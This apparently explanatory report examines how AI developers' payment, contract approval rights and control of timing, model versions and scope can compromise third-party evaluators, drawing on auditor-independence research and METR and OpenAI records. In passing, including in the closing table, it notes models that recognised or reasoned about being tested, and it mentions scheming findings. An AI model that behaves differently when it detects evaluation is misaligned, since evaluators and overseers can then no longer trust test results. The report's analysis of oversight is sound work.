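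A developer can have a lot of control over one project even if it supplies little of an organisation's income, and revenue shares would not reveal that control. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those questions and has access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch held back.

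An announcement that mentions several funders doesn't necessarily show how much the recipient depends on any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, from another nonprofit safety lab, rules out a single donor. But based on the total and the word "multi-funder" alone, one donor could still have given nearly all of the money.

Some companies' investor documents contain the figures that outsiders want. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported on one set. Mercor, which supplies contractors to help train AI models, had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor sells training data rather than evaluations, so its figure can't be used to estimate Irregular's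 or Apollo's, but it does show how dependent a fast-growing supplier to these companies can become.

Mercor's 91 per cent is also the combined share of a group of customers, and OpenAI alone might account for a fifth of its revenue or most of it. When an evaluator has bad news about one model, the share of its revenue that comes from that model's developer matters most. The group's share also matters if other developers would prefer a discreet evaluator too, or if they all cut their testing budgets at once.

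### Which evaluators depend on developers

Irregular's founders have said that the company relies on AI developers for revenue. It probably depends heavily on one developer, since few of its customers are publicly known and some of the contracts were large, but each developer's share of its revenue is unknown.

Apollo is a likely case too, though the evidence is less direct. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records an early grant of $2,178,700, which followed support in June 2023. Apollo has since adopted a policy of generally charging market rates, and it says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, a job advertisement with a deadline in January 2026, described evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks, or roughly 26 a year.

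System card credits add little evidence of how much Apollo depends on each customer. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, names seven of the models whose system cards include Apollo's evaluations, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Treating those credits as revenue would give OpenAI a 57 per cent share and Apollo a Herfindahl index of 0.51, but the list is incomplete and some of the tests predate the charging policy. Apollo says it also has a separate team building software that monitors AI agents. Sales of that software could reduce its dependence on evaluation fees.

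METR, by contrast, has historically refused payment from developers for evaluations. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's donors. But METR still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or pays, and that the developer controls the terms in either case. Epoch does receive fees from developers, but its published accounts of its funding show that these are a minority of its income and that it depends on a donor.

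Public records don't show how much Gray Swan, Haize Labs and Goodfire depend on a few customers. All three are private American companies, which generally don't have to publish accounts. Evidence that one of them worked for a developer doesn't show how much of its revenue came from that work. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose when a single customer supplies 10 per cent or more of their revenue, although they don't have to name the customer. An evaluator could voluntarily follow the same rule without revealing any fee.

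## What research on financial auditors shows about large clients

Even if Irregular published every customer's share of its revenue, outsiders would not know whether it was more lenient with the largest one. Researchers have studied the same question for decades in financial auditing, where companies also choose and pay the firms that check them. Because audit reports are public and many countries make companies disclose what they pay their auditors, researchers can compare how auditors treat important clients with how they treat the rest.

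### How researchers measure importance and quality

Researchers can measure a client's importance as a share of the revenue of the whole firm, the local office or the individual partner, and the choice greatly affects the result. Suppose a client pays $2 million a year to a firm with annual revenue of $8 billion. That fee is 0.025 per cent of the firm's revenue, but 10 per cent for a local office that earns $20 million and 40 per cent for a partner whose clients pay a total of $5 million.

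Audit quality is harder to measure because outsiders cannot see how well an auditor did the work, so researchers rely on a few indirect signs.

Abnormal accruals are the most common measure of audit quality. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that hasn't arrived as cash, such as a sale in December that the customer pays for in February. Managers have some freedom over when to count such items, and a lenient auditor lets them use it to make profits look better. Researchers estimate how much managers used this freedom by predicting a company's normal accruals from its revenue growth and its property and equipment, based on other companies in the same industry. Abnormal accruals are the difference between the actual and predicted figures. If a company with $100 million in assets reports $10 million in profit and $4 million in cash from operations, its accruals are $6 million. If its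 predicted accruals are $2 million, its abnormal accruals are $4 million, or 4 per cent of assets.

Abnormal accruals are a crude measure of how much managers distort profits. In Reynolds and Francis's data, they averaged 8.7 per cent of the previous year's assets, ignoring whether they raised or lowered profits. Managers at a typical company are unlikely to have distorted profits by that much, so much of the figure is probably ordinary business that the model fails to predict.

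A going-concern warning is a statement in the audit report that the company may not survive the coming year. It resembles an adverse finding about an AI model, since the auditor decides whether to issue it and the client usually doesn't want it. Some studies count all modified opinions, meaning any audit report that isn't completely clean. More warnings don't always mean better audits, because an auditor can wrongly warn about a healthy company.

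A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, and it suggests that the auditor approved a serious error. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) cites a survey in which auditors and investors rated restatements the best public sign of a poor audit. But restatements are rare, and they reveal only errors that somebody later found.

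### Evidence from the United States and Australia

Reynolds and Francis tested whether auditors are more lenient with large clients, using data on 6,747 American companies and the 499 local Big Five accounting offices that audited them in 1996. Their test of going-concern warnings covered only the 2,439 companies that had lost money or had negative cash flow. Auditors had issued warnings to 224 of these, or 9.2 per cent.

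The auditors were slightly stricter with important clients. By the paper's estimate, a ten-percentage-point higher share of an office's business was associated with about 13 per cent higher odds of a client receiving a warning, after accounting for the client's financial health. This result was borderline, because a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance 6 per cent of the time if there were no real one. In a broader sample of 4,952 companies, the same ten-point difference was associated with abnormal accruals that were lower by about 0.4 per cent of assets. The statistical evidence for this second result was much stronger, but the effect was small.

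The importance measure has a serious weakness because it greatly understates differences in client size. American companies did not yet disclose audit fees, so Reynolds and Francis divided the logarithm of a client's sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's public clients. If an office has two clients, one with sales of $1 billion and the other with $10 million, the larger accounts for 99 per cent of the combined sales but only 60 per cent on this measure. The measure therefore depends mostly on how many public clients an office has, and the results may partly show that small offices are stricter. The going-concern result still held when they excluded offices with fewer than three public clients.

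Much better data became available in 2001, when American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, such as consulting. The first disclosures surprised the regulator, which had relied on data suggesting that little more than a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. In a sample of 3,074 companies, over 95 per cent bought such services, which made up about half of the average company's payments to its auditor. Estimates of AI vendors' income based on partial records could be just as wrong.

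Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used these disclosures to look for signs of leniency. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals. They were also more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by a cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. A typical company's chance of just reaching the forecast rose by 8 per cent when the non-audit share of its fees moved from the lowest quarter of companies to the highest.

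By contrast, companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer signs of managed profits, perhaps because higher fees pay for more work. Likewise, an AI developer that pays more for an evaluation may get a more thorough test. The concern raised by Frankel and colleagues seems to apply more to a vendor that earns most of its money advising a developer privately and also writes the report meant to reassure the public.

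Their main measure does not capture client importance. A company that pays $1 million for its audit and $1 million for consulting has the same fee mix whether its auditor earns $10 million or $10 billion. In *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, Chung and Kallapur (2003) divided clients' fees by the auditor's total American revenue and by an estimate of the local office's revenue. In a sample of 1,871 Big Five clients, they found no significant relationship between these ratios and abnormal accruals. They also found none among companies with more opportunity to manage their profits or weaker corporate governance, where leniency should have been easiest to find.

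DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found a similar result for going-concern warnings. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, they reported no relationship between auditors' readiness to issue these warnings and their audit fees, other fees or total fees. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed what they could gain from pleasing a client. In Australia, where companies had disclosed fees for much longer, Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002), in *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, measured each client's importance to both the national firm and the local office. They found that neither measure affected how often auditors qualified their opinions, meaning that they objected to part of the accounts.

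Later reviews have not settled the argument over consulting fees. The meta-analysis *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* found that higher fees for other services went with worse financial reporting, but the correlation was only 0.02, which would explain 0.04 per cent of the variation between companies. Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found no clear harm to actual audit quality. Of the 19 going-concern studies they list, ten found no effect, four found harm and five had mixed results. A count like this can hide a real effect, because going-concern warnings are rare and many studies were too small to detect a modest change. The review did find that investors usually trusted audits less when the auditor also earned large consulting fees. A developer that commissions a test to reassure outsiders has reason to care about this loss of trust even if its evaluator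 is honest.

The profession also had a stake in the answer. In 2000, while the American regulator was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, Francis sent it the study of local offices and argued that no evidence supported the fear of fee dependence. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five. Yet the meta-analysis quotes a 2004 article in which he wrote that the Frankel study had upset "the accounting establishment". He observed that leading journals seldom publish replications or studies that find no effect, but had done so on this subject. The run of reassuring results may therefore be somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

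### Legal risk and the level of analysis

Legal risk appears to explain some of the disagreement between studies. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public inspector for auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* (Li, 2009) compared auditors' treatment of financially distressed companies before and after the act. In 2001, a client's share of the local office's fees had no significant relationship with whether it received a going-concern warning, but in 2003, clients with a larger share were more likely to receive one.

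The change did not last. Kao, Li and Zhang (2014) extended the data to 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence...* and found little relationship after 2003. They concluded that auditors had probably reacted to a period of intense public scrutiny. Their result is a reason not to judge a new AI auditing law by its first year.

The clearest evidence that auditors can favour important clients comes from China. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, compared individual auditors' decisions in two periods. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to clients that mattered more to them. From 2001 to 2004, when Chinese law and regulation had become more favourable to investors, they were more likely to issue modified opinions to these clients. Records of regulatory sanctions supported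 the same conclusion. Other things changed in China during those years, so the comparison cannot prove that the reforms caused the reversal. But the reversal is what one would expect if auditors are tempted to favour important clients and stronger enforcement makes doing so too risky.

In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi also found that Chinese audit partners did lower-quality audits for important clients. They measured quality by audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before the accounts are published. Companies do not disclose these adjustments, which are valuable evidence because they show part of the negotiation between auditor and client.

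*Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* (Hossain, Coulton and Wang, 2023) found a different pattern in Australia, where partners sign audit reports in their own names. Clients that supplied more of a partner's audit fees got more going-concern warnings and had smaller abnormal accruals. The study covered 2,939 listed companies from 2003 to 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?* The article also reports that the researchers assumed a lower risk of lawsuits than in the United States. If the risk was lower, lawsuits can't be the only thing that keeps auditors strict. *Client importance and audit quality* (2025), a study of Spanish listed companies, found better quality for clients that mattered more to the office, but worse quality for clients that mattered more to the firm.

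| Study | Individual partner or auditor | Local office | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and Francis, US, 1996 | Not tested | Stricter with important clients | No difference |
| Craswell and colleagues, Australia | Not tested | No difference | No difference |
| Chung and Kallapur, US | Not tested | No difference | No difference |
| Li, US | Not tested | No difference in 2001; stricter in 2003 | Not tested |
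| Chen, Sun and Wu, China | More lenient to 2000; stricter from 2001 | Possibly more lenient to 2000 | Not tested |
| Hossain and colleagues, Australia, 2003–2017 | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| *Client importance and audit quality*, Spain, 2010–2022 | Unclear | Stricter, judging by accruals | More lenient, judging by accruals |

Results differ by level partly because a client makes up a much larger share of an office's client base than of the whole firm's. Reynolds and Francis calculated that the largest client of each Big Five firm accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the combined sales of all the companies the firm audited. Losing that client would hardly matter to the firm, so a test at the firm level has little chance of detecting leniency. The average client accounted for about 8 per cent of the combined sales of its office's clients, which is enough to affect jobs and partners'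 pay.

Incentives also differ within a firm. A partner who keeps an important client may get most of the benefit, while colleagues in other cities share the damage from a scandal. Leniency should therefore be most tempting for individual partners, as the early Chinese results suggest. Large firms can guard against this by having other partners review the work. An office with one dominant client also belongs to a national firm with thousands of other clients to protect, so office-level results may understate the risk of leniency at a small, independent AI evaluator.

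Another problem with all these studies is that clients and fees do not match up at random. Risky companies may pay more because their audits take longer, and a cautious auditor may refuse a large client that looks dishonest. Either could hide an effect of dependence or create a false one.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 factories, each of which normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, they assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had a random fifth of the auditor's readings remeasured. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the ordinary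 system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest people. Because the experiment changed assignment, pay and checking together, it can't show how much each contributed, or whether paying evaluators from a central fund would achieve much if nobody rechecked their work.

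### The 15 per cent rules

The international ethics code for accountants limits the share of an audit firm's fees that can come from one client, and the limits apply without proof that the auditor has been lenient. If a public-interest entity (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) supplies more than 15 per cent of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and decide whether a review by an outside accountant, before it signs the second year's opinion, would be an adequate safeguard. If the share stays above 15 per cent for five years in a row, the firm must resign after the fifth audit, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that the public interest requires it to continue. For other audit clients the limit is 30 per cent for five years, and crossing it leads to an outside review rather than resignation.

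Under EU Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that has received more than 15 per cent of its total fees from one public-interest entity in each of the last three years must tell that client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work before the audit report is issued. If the share remains above 15 per cent, the committee decides whether the auditor may stay, for at most two more years. The decision is therefore made by part of the client's own board, although that part is supposed to be independent of management.

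The 15 per cent figure is a convention, and researchers have not found that auditors' honesty drops sharply at that level. Both limits apply to the whole firm, so the largest accounting firms never come near them. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian rule of thumb from the 1990s that applied 15 per cent to a single office, which would catch far more cases.

The firm-wide limit would severely affect AI evaluation vendors because they are small. A vendor with six equal clients would exceed the limit with every one of them. If the five-year rule applied, it would have to drop all six, and a market that already has too few evaluators would lose another. An outside review before publication would be a more practical rule to copy. Another evaluator could check whether the conclusions match the data, although the developer would have to give that evaluator access to confidential material.

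### How far auditors resemble AI evaluators

The most obvious difference between auditors and AI evaluators is the number of clients. The offices that Reynolds and Francis studied had an average of 13.5 publicly listed clients, as well as private ones. About three-quarters of the distressed companies in their sample had a share of 8 per cent or less on their measure. For Irregular, the largest customer's share would be at least 20 per cent if the publicly known customers were the only ones. The reassuring American results therefore come mostly from clients that mattered much less to their auditors than a leading developer probably matters to a specialised vendor. In the earlier numerical example, hiding bad news was profitable only when a client supplied more than 40 per cent of profits. If the real threshold were near that, most of these studies would find no leniency even if the theory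 were correct.

AI evaluators also face less liability than auditors do. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor, and Reynolds and Francis noted that a claim for a 10 per cent fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. An AI evaluator's contract is with the developer, so someone harmed by a model would first have to show that the evaluator owed them a legal duty. Even if they won, they could recover only what a small vendor and its insurer could pay. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practices, but they also warn against leaving a gap in liability. The American and Chinese results suggest that this concern is justified.

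Financial auditors also answer to inspectors. In 2002, the United States created an inspector that reads auditors' working papers, so it can catch an auditor that stopped looking too early, which no published report would reveal. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

Professional licences give individual auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients. An accountant who signs a false report may never work as an auditor again, and a partner can cite that risk when a client asks for a favour. AI evaluators have no equivalent licence, though Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme. The law also requires listed companies to have an audit, so a company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another licensed firm. An AI developer can often drop its evaluator without hiring another,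 unless a law or its own published policy requires outside testing.

Standard audit opinions make pressure from clients easier to resist and to study. An auditor has to decide whether there is substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year, and readers know what it means if the report contains no such warning. Evaluators of AI models write in their own words about different tests, often without a pass mark. A developer can ask an evaluator to replace "some signs of" with "limited evidence of", and researchers could not count the result as a missing warning. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard report structure and four levels of assurance, which would tell readers how far an evaluator relied on the developer's word. They say the best current practice reaches only the lowest level. A standard structure would help, but it would not by itself establish how bad a result must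 be before the evaluator has to warn the public.

When a company goes bankrupt, anybody can check whether its auditor gave a warning the year before. Some failures in AI evaluation are just as easy to expose, because thousands of people attack a popular model's safeguards as soon as it is on sale, and a jailbreak that works is hard to deny. For these failures, a vendor may face a higher risk of exposure than an auditor does. The risk is much lower for findings about scheming, or about models that a developer uses only internally, because few outsiders can repeat the tests. If a vendor kept quiet about a dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint and the developer then retrained the model, the public version might show no trace of it.

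## What published contract terms let developers control

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. Under those terms, an evaluator needs OpenAI's written permission to publish findings about a version that was never publicly released, even after a later version has gone on sale. An evaluator that finds dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint therefore may not be free to disclose it.

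### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI calls the three excerpts illustrative. They seem to come from at least two contracts, because the evaluator is a "Supplier" in the first two, while the third uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party".

The first excerpt lets a supplier use its work for research, publication or teaching if the use isn't commercial, if it reveals no confidential information without permission, and if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't limit its reasons for refusing. An evaluator relying on this clause alone couldn't hold OpenAI to its stated purposes of protecting secrets and checking facts. OpenAI left out parts of the contracts, so the full terms may be more generous.

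The same excerpt makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential. Each saved version counts separately, and is unreleased if the public doesn't have it on the day the evaluator proposes to publish. If an evaluator tests a checkpoint in March and OpenAI releases a retrained version in April, the rule still covers everything the March checkpoint produced, though not results from the released version. It also covers helpful-only versions, so some of the most alarming findings about what a model could do without its safeguards are likely to stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release them.

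The second excerpt is broader and makes all of the supplier's work product confidential, whichever model it came from. Work product normally means whatever a contractor produces, such as data, notes and reports, although OpenAI didn't publish its own definition. The supplier may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, this restriction would stop the supplier from warning another developer about a flaw its models share with OpenAI's, unless OpenAI agreed or the information was already public.

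The third excerpt is milder. Secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish noncommercial work based on the public version of a model without approval. They may also disclose what a law or court requires, if they try to limit the disclosure. That exception wouldn't cover a voluntary warning to a regulator, and the developer will probably have replaced the model before the two years are over.

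The second excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which probably helps OpenAI in negotiations. If OpenAI reopened a deal, the vendor couldn't tell others what the two sides had agreed. Vendors also can't compare fees or find out who negotiated a weaker approval clause.

The ban on commercial use could also matter to vendors. The first excerpt covers cases where the supplier keeps the right to use its work and cases where OpenAI "licenses back" that right, so OpenAI evidently owns the work under some contracts. If work product includes test software written during the job, the vendor can't freely reuse it for other customers and is more exposed to hold-up. Vendors could reduce this risk by building their tools before they sign.

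None of the excerpts covers fees. OpenAI discusses them only in the accompanying post, where it offers to pay every assessor and promises that pay never depends on results. It says it pays because outside testing needs stable funding. The promise is welcome, but a vendor that thought OpenAI had broken it might have to reveal confidential terms to prove the breach.

These contracts may already be out of date. In September 2026, developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI has since published newer principles for outside assessments (linked in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

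### How OpenAI has used its right of review

The most specific account of a review comes from METR's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI let anyone download. Before releasing it, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could do with it in biology or cyberattacks. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In one of the urgent recommendations, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria to decide when a model reaches "High" capability, a danger threshold in the company's safety policy. METR judged that OpenAI had only partly complied.

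METR's draft discussion of that recommendation mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats pre-release drafts as confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the change in a footnote and said that its conclusions stayed the same.

METR still reported its criticism that OpenAI had published no clear criteria, and that the company said it had internal thresholds but didn't share them. But the deleted reference concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished, and readers can't tell whether the differences between the drafts were trivial or embarrassing. OpenAI's request for confidentiality may have been sincere, but it still removed useful evidence. METR takes no payment, but OpenAI could still get this change because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement to see the material.

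METR says its GPT-5 report went through a similar review, again without changes to its conclusions. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given the company.

METR uses the checklist to ask about things it can't test for itself, such as whether training gave the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarised OpenAI's answers and cautioned that it had not verified them, so it had to trust OpenAI. For one assumption, METR disclosed only that OpenAI had shared confidential information, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

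METR sent OpenAI a draft of that report on 14 November 2025 and published it on 19 November, so the review can't have delayed it by more than five days. In a note in the report, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving METR's conclusions about risk. METR added that OpenAI still had "the legal right to block us from sharing conclusions about risk" if they depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It included almost the same note in its GPT-5.6 Sol report seven months later. The informal understanding seems to have worked, but it could stop protecting METR if OpenAI's management changed or a finding were damaging enough.

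### What other developers have agreed to

Anthropic has let METR review Anthropic's risk assessments. It gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and later a revised version. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix comparing the two reviews. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. Because both versions of the review are public, readers can see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic rewrote its text, which they can't do when an evaluator publishes only an approved final draft.

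A pilot in early 2026 shows more of the terms that Anthropic and Google have accepted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

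The companies kept the right to redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report.

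METR acknowledged that it needed the companies' goodwill and that this influenced the decision to offer a silent exit. It also said it had contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator without commercial ties might also have dropped weak claims. Still, METR took no fee and no company could veto the text, so this is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's need for future access can affect a report.

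### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also set out the terms they think they need. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, issued *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Its authors, as cited by Kalkar and colleagues, include people now at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology. The Forum names work by the same three organisations as examples of early adoption, so the examples are little evidence of how the standard fares outside the group that wrote it.

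*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AEF-1 covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, which means keeping people with a conflict of interest out of an evaluation. AEF-1 also requires that the developer have no "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts. OpenAI's promise about pay fits the standard's concern with pay that depends on results. OpenAI's approval clause is harder to judge. A right to block one report isn't obviously control over an organisation, but a vendor that needs its customer's consent to publish doesn't fully control its work.

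Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the rules on conflicts. The standard's checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who has just left the company or hopes to join it. METR could correctly answer "No" to that question even though one person on its assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. The standard could easily adopt the rule used by the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

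He also argues that AEF-1 can't prevent a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. That gap is more serious than the one about employment, and better disclosure wouldn't close it, because an evaluator can list every past payment and job offer and still fear that the developer won't invite it back.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether an evaluation meets the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study a set of evaluation projects, but judged access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were undisclosed.

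The AI Evaluator Forum was more explicit about publication and retaliation in its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside developers, but its conditions would also suit ordinary commissioned tests. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, narrower non-disclosure agreements and direct contact with the company's board.

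| | OpenAI's published excerpts | METR's early 2026 pilot | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a report | OpenAI can withhold written approval | No veto over the public report | No veto |
| Changing a report | No express right, but OpenAI can ask for changes before approving | Companies can redact their own non-public information | Time-limited redactions for a few reasons, such as security and privacy |
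| Ending the relationship | Not covered | Companies can leave silently before approving disclosures | Protection from retaliation, with funding that survives bad findings |

### Stopping a report, changing it or leaving

The best-documented control is OpenAI's power to stop publication, which appears in both its contract language and METR's notes. An evaluator can avoid it by testing only public models without signing an agreement. Three of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* had no company involvement, and all three were on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

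The published excerpts don't give OpenAI a right to rewrite a report, but it hardly needs one, because an evaluator that wants approval before launch day has good reason to accept a small change. The gpt-oss footnote documents one request for such a change. Redaction rights are narrower than approval rights because they let a company delete its own secrets but not delay the rest of the report. A developer could still use them to remove the evidence for a criticism, making the criticism look unsupported.

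The power to end the relationship may be the most important, and it is the hardest to find in a contract because a developer needs no clause to avoid hiring an evaluator again. Contracts can cover access that is already under way, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes terms for revoking access among reasonable security measures. A developer needs to be able to cut off an evaluator that leaks a model, but unless the contract lists the permitted reasons, the developer could also cut off one that found something embarrassing.

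None of these texts shows how often developers use their powers. METR's accounts describe a few limited cuts and no changed conclusions, which is mildly reassuring about how OpenAI treats one prominent, unpaid evaluator but much less informative about how a small vendor that needs the fee is treated. Even if OpenAI had blocked one report in five, the other four could still truthfully carry a note that their conclusions hadn't changed, and the evaluator whose report was blocked might breach its contract by telling anyone.

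## How developers set the time, model version and scope of pre-release tests

A developer can shape an evaluation before there is a draft to approve, because it decides when the evaluator gets the model and which version. In November 2025, OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 4th and another on the 7th. On the 11th, it told METR that the second checkpoint was final. On the 12th, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th.

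Everything in METR's report dates from after the warning, except some results labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. The evaluation nominally took two weeks, but METR had two days between the warning and the draft, and a week before publication.

### Why time, version and scope matter

Evaluators need time mainly for elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. They have to fix broken tasks, work out whether failures come from the model or from a badly set up test, and build software that lets the model use tools. METR had about ten days to test o1-preview in 2024. Small changes to METR's software raised the model's scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities, which a developer needs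 in order to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Some dangerous abilities also show up only occasionally. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If the true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator with time for only three attempts has a 73 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With ten attempts, the chance is still 35 per cent. UK AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

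The model version tested matters because developers keep training models while outsiders test them. After its pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, which did better and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Anyone relying on the earlier test would have underestimated the model. An early checkpoint can also make a model look worse than it is if the developer later fixes the faults the evaluator found.

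A narrow scope can leave out the risk that matters most. For example, a test of what a model knows about cyberattacks doesn't show whether the developer's filters would stop a criminal from using that knowledge. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments focus on models and seldom cover safeguards or how companies manage risk.

Pre-release tests also tend to miss harm that a model could do inside the company, where staff may use it for weeks before customers do. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. The risks METR was studying included internal use and theft of the model, both of which can happen before launch.

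### What evaluators got from 2024 to 2026

The table below draws on METR's own reports and on OpenAI's system cards for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model and date | Evaluator | Time | Version and access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | About 10 days | o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini | No confident upper limit on ability |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access began a week before release | Earlier checkpoint; some of OpenAI's own results | Preliminary tests only |
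| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints; some of OpenAI's own results | Tests of a fully trained model give only limited assurance |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Model's reasoning in some tests; background information | Access came too late for the best time to act |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Apollo | Not stated | Normal and helpful-only versions; rate-limited access to reasoning | Model often reasoned about being tested, so good behaviour was hard to interpret |
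| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early and final checkpoints; visible reasoning | Late bug warning; alignment not covered |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April | Two checkpoints slightly different from the released model; biology filters off | No systematic test of resistance to jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo | Not stated | Representative checkpoint of the final model | Model often recognised the tests |
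| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Six hours to find a jailbreak; total not stated | Representative launch checkpoint and one that refused less | Final safeguards not verified |
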